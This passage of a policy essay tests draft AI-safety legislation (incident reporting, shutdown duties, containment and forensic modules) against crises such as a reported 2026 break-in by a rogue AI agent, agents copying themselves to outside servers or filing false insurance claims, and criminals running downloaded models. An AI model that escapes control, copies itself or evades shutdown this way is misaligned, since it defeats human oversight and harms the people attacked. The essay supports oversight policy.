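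The worked draft needs a containment module for this crisis because the core punishes late reports but not careless tests. The module would include rules on isolating test environments from the internet and monitoring them in real time. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An advocate with a finished containment module could have offered it then.

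The draft fails in some other ways. An agent that files thousands of false insurance claims through a public website doesn't break into any system, so the company doesn't have to report it. If an agent copies itself to outside servers, the company doesn't run that copy, so it has no duty to stop it.

A report can also expose a company to lawsuits. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and blames the hack on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A company that expects to be sued will probably report as little as it can. The Incident Reporting Act would keep reports out of court cases against the company that filed them. It would also stop regulators from using the information to regulate that company, except to deal with a danger or enforce the reporting duty. The limit on regulators seems too generous, since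 better rules are a main reason to collect reports. Protecting the report itself from use in private lawsuits might be enough.

### Attacks with downloadable models

Suppose criminals download an AI model and use it to attack hundreds of hospitals and water companies. The reporting duty applies only if the developer spent enough to fall under the Act and learns of the attacks. The duties to pause and shut down copies don't apply, because the criminals run their own copies.

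Without the words "that it runs", the Act would require a developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model anywhere. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the Act would in effect ban companies from publishing the weights of their most expensive models. Somebody could create this ban by accident by deleting those three words in a hurried negotiation. Some legislators may want such a ban, but they should choose it openly.

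This crisis needs a module for companies that rent out computing power. It could require them to suspend a customer within hours of a government notice that the customer is running attacks. It could also require developers to test a model before publishing its weights. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, points out in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that users can train the safeguards out of an open model. The tests should therefore measure what a model can do without its safeguards.

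The module would not stop criminals who own their chips, and a foreign developer could ignore it. Someone could also modify a cheap model and make it dangerous. The Incident Reporting Act covers anyone whose changes push a model over the threshold, and the worked draft should do the same.

A module that suits cyberattacks may not suit other dangers. Leicht notes that early access to a powerful model lets defenders repair their software before attackers get the model. Early access would help much less against a model that can design pathogens, because nobody could make and stockpile vaccines against every pathogen it could design.

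### A cause that takes months to find

In the last test, an attack in January cuts off a region's electricity for a week and people die. In September, investigators discover that the attackers used a leading company's AI model to plan it.

The company has to report within 72 hours of learning this, so it would report in September. The event trigger covers break-ins by the model itself, so it may not cover break-ins by people who used the model for advice. A pause would do little good by then anyway, because the company may have retired the model. It may also have deleted the records of how the attackers used it.

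The political problem is worse. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* (2025) that a policy window opens when the harm happens, long before anyone has traced its cause. He compares this with COVID-19, where serious discussion of a possible laboratory leak began only years after the deaths. In January, legislators would therefore probably pass a law on power grid security.

A forensic module could help by requiring AI companies to keep, for say two years, records of conversations that their systems had flagged as dangerous. After a major disaster, investigators would have to publish within 60 days whether they had found any sign that AI played a part. The second duty fits in one sentence, so an advocate could ask for it in the January bill on power grids, before anybody knows that AI was involved. Chatham House also wants governments and companies to develop forensic tools for AI before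 a crisis.

The January bill could make the containment module take effect automatically if investigators find a link to AI. That way, legislators would vote on the module while they were still alarmed. But AI companies could reasonably object to new rules before there was any evidence against them, and they might well get the clause removed.

The forensic module would miss conversations that nobody flagged. Keeping every conversation would fix that, but it would greatly reduce the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. Sixty days may also be too short for a difficult investigation.

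### Leicht's objection and the replies

Leicht doubts that advocates should rely on a shock. Good safeguards may prevent small disasters until a determined group causes an enormous one, and near misses rarely become major news. A shock may also concern the wrong problem. A deepfake that panics the stock market would bring in different experts and lead to different laws, and a wave of job losses would bring in unions and employers. He thinks the first big shock matters most because politicians take their positions then, and later shocks have less effect.

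He also expects governments to respond with outdated plans. In the 1930s France, alarmed by Germany's behaviour, hurried to complete the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications designed to stop attacks like those of the First World War. In 1940 German motorised forces went around it through the Ardennes.

The events of 2026 support only part of this. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody but helped produce several bills and the White House Accord, so near misses can matter more than Leicht expected. His worry about the wrong shock looks better supported. In the ChinaTalk interview, he says the American approach focuses too much on cyberattacks because it formed around the hacking abilities of one Anthropic model, Mythos. In *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, the head of an advocacy think tank likewise complains that another Anthropic model, Fable 5, drew policymakers'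 attention while they worried about the wrong risks.

Modules, which Chatham House recommends, could help, but only if somebody has already written the right one. The worked draft handles escaped agents fairly well on its own but does very little about downloadable models or a crisis whose cause emerges late.

Some AI safety advocates reply that each policy organisation should keep a response plan for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and revise it twice a year. The plan would list specific tasks, such as calling a named contact on a congressional committee. The organisation would then work backwards from these tasks to find out which relationships and drafts it still lacks. The advocates accept that the guesses will probably be wrong, but think an imperfect plan is better than none. They also warn that a group that declares a crisis too early could damage everyone else's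 credibility.

Regular revision answers much of the Maginot objection, because a draft is far easier to change than a fortress, though this advantage mostly disappears once the draft becomes law. Neither reply helps if nobody notices that AI caused the disaster, so Leicht's own suggestion to invest in ways to trace AI's role seems the most useful. He also recommends alliances with groups that work on other AI harms, which would give advocates a reason to write modules for shocks outside their own field.

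### Striking one clause at a time

Suppose that legislators have three days to pass the worked draft. They keep the core but remove another clause to win votes.

Without the delegation, the Secretary can't lower the spending figures or write a standard for shutdown tests. The deadline default applies whenever no valid standard is in force, so it becomes permanent after a year. Legislators who removed the delegation to limit the government's power would have required every leading AI service to go offline for ten minutes twice a year.

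The spending figures would also become outdated. If training needs fell to a third each year, the rate used earlier, and prices stayed constant, a model that cost $100 million in computing to train when the Act passed would cost about $11 million two years later and $3.7 million after three. The $10 million stage would keep such models under the reporting duty for about two years, but the shutdown duty would stop covering them almost immediately.

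**Without the default**, a company still has to test its off switch, but it can choose an easy test. It might switch off one spare server or ask its engineers to describe what they would do. The Secretary could write a proper standard but would be under less pressure to do so. In the earlier incentive calculation, *D* is zero, so a company that dislikes the standard loses nothing by delaying it.

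Without the review clause, the Secretary's power to shut down a model never expires. Legislators might strike the clause to avoid an awkward vote in 2029, without thinking much about the power. The drafter can prevent this by putting the date in the sentence that grants the power: "Until May 1, 2029, the Secretary may order...". Anyone who wanted to make the power permanent would then have to remove the date deliberately.

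The two House bills would lose more. If legislators cut the rulemaking from the Kill Switch Act, the government could order a company to shut down a model, but no company would have to build the means to do so. If they cut the designation clause from the Incident Reporting Act, its seven-day deadline would apply to no one.

### Why the core must be tolerable alone

Legislators who can keep or strike each of these three clauses can produce eight laws. All eight include the core, but only four include any given clause. If each clause has an independent 80 percent chance of surviving, all three survive only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Clauses can also fail after passage, when an agency writes no rule or officials suspend a default. If each clause's chance is 50 percent once those failures are counted, the core ends up alone one time in eight, as often as the full package survives.

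The core should therefore be a law that its supporters would still want, and that companies could tolerate for years, even if the rest of the proposal never took effect. A core can fail this test by being too weak, as the Incident Reporting Act would be without designations. It can also be too harsh. For example, a core might forbid a company to run any model that has broken into another organisation's computers until the Secretary approves a repair under rules to be issued later. If those rules were never issued, the pause could become permanent.

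The worked core mostly passes. Companies can comply without waiting for a rule, and the government gets no open-ended power. Its figures would become outdated, but legislators could use the reports to see what to fix. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, defends SB 53 on similar grounds. Acting too early can entrench ineffective rules and waiting can leave people exposed, so a law that produces evidence is a sensible start. The report also predicts that early choices, such as how to sort incident reports, will shape California's approach for years. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a gap in one state's definition of an incident could spread to the others.

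California has already dropped both of the worked draft's main duties once, though not in a hurry. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to be able to shut their models down. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, normally allows 15 days for a report and doesn't require a shutdown capability. Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have accepted the original.

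Some drafters may prefer a core that nobody could tolerate alone, to force legislators to keep the rest. The automatic budget cuts of 2011 relied on the same idea, and they took effect anyway. A more serious objection is that a tolerable core makes the other clauses easier to drop, since legislators can strike them and still claim a success. That drawback is real but probably worth accepting, because the drafter has little control over which clauses survive hurried amendment.

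### A checklist for layered proposals

| Question | Failure in the example |
|---|---|
| Do the main duties start even if no agency writes a rule? | The Kill Switch Act requires no off switch until CISA acts. |
| Does the definition of an incident cover the most recent one? | SB 53 missed the Hugging Face break-in, and a testing exclusion could do the same. |
| Do the duties reach everyone who can cause the harm? | The worked draft can't stop copies that criminals run themselves. |
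| Will evidence survive until someone finds the cause? | The company could delete its records before September. |
| Could people live with the default permanently? | Without the delegation, the ten-minute shutdowns never end. |
| Is a duty still demanding if its default disappears? | Companies could choose an easy shutdown test. |
| Does each emergency power have its end date in the same sentence? | Without the review clause, the shutdown power becomes permanent. |
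| Has anyone tested the draft in the past six months against a crisis it was not written for? | The draft suited escaped agents but not downloadable models. |
| Would supporters and companies accept the core as the whole law for five years? | The Incident Reporting Act without designations would bind nobody. |
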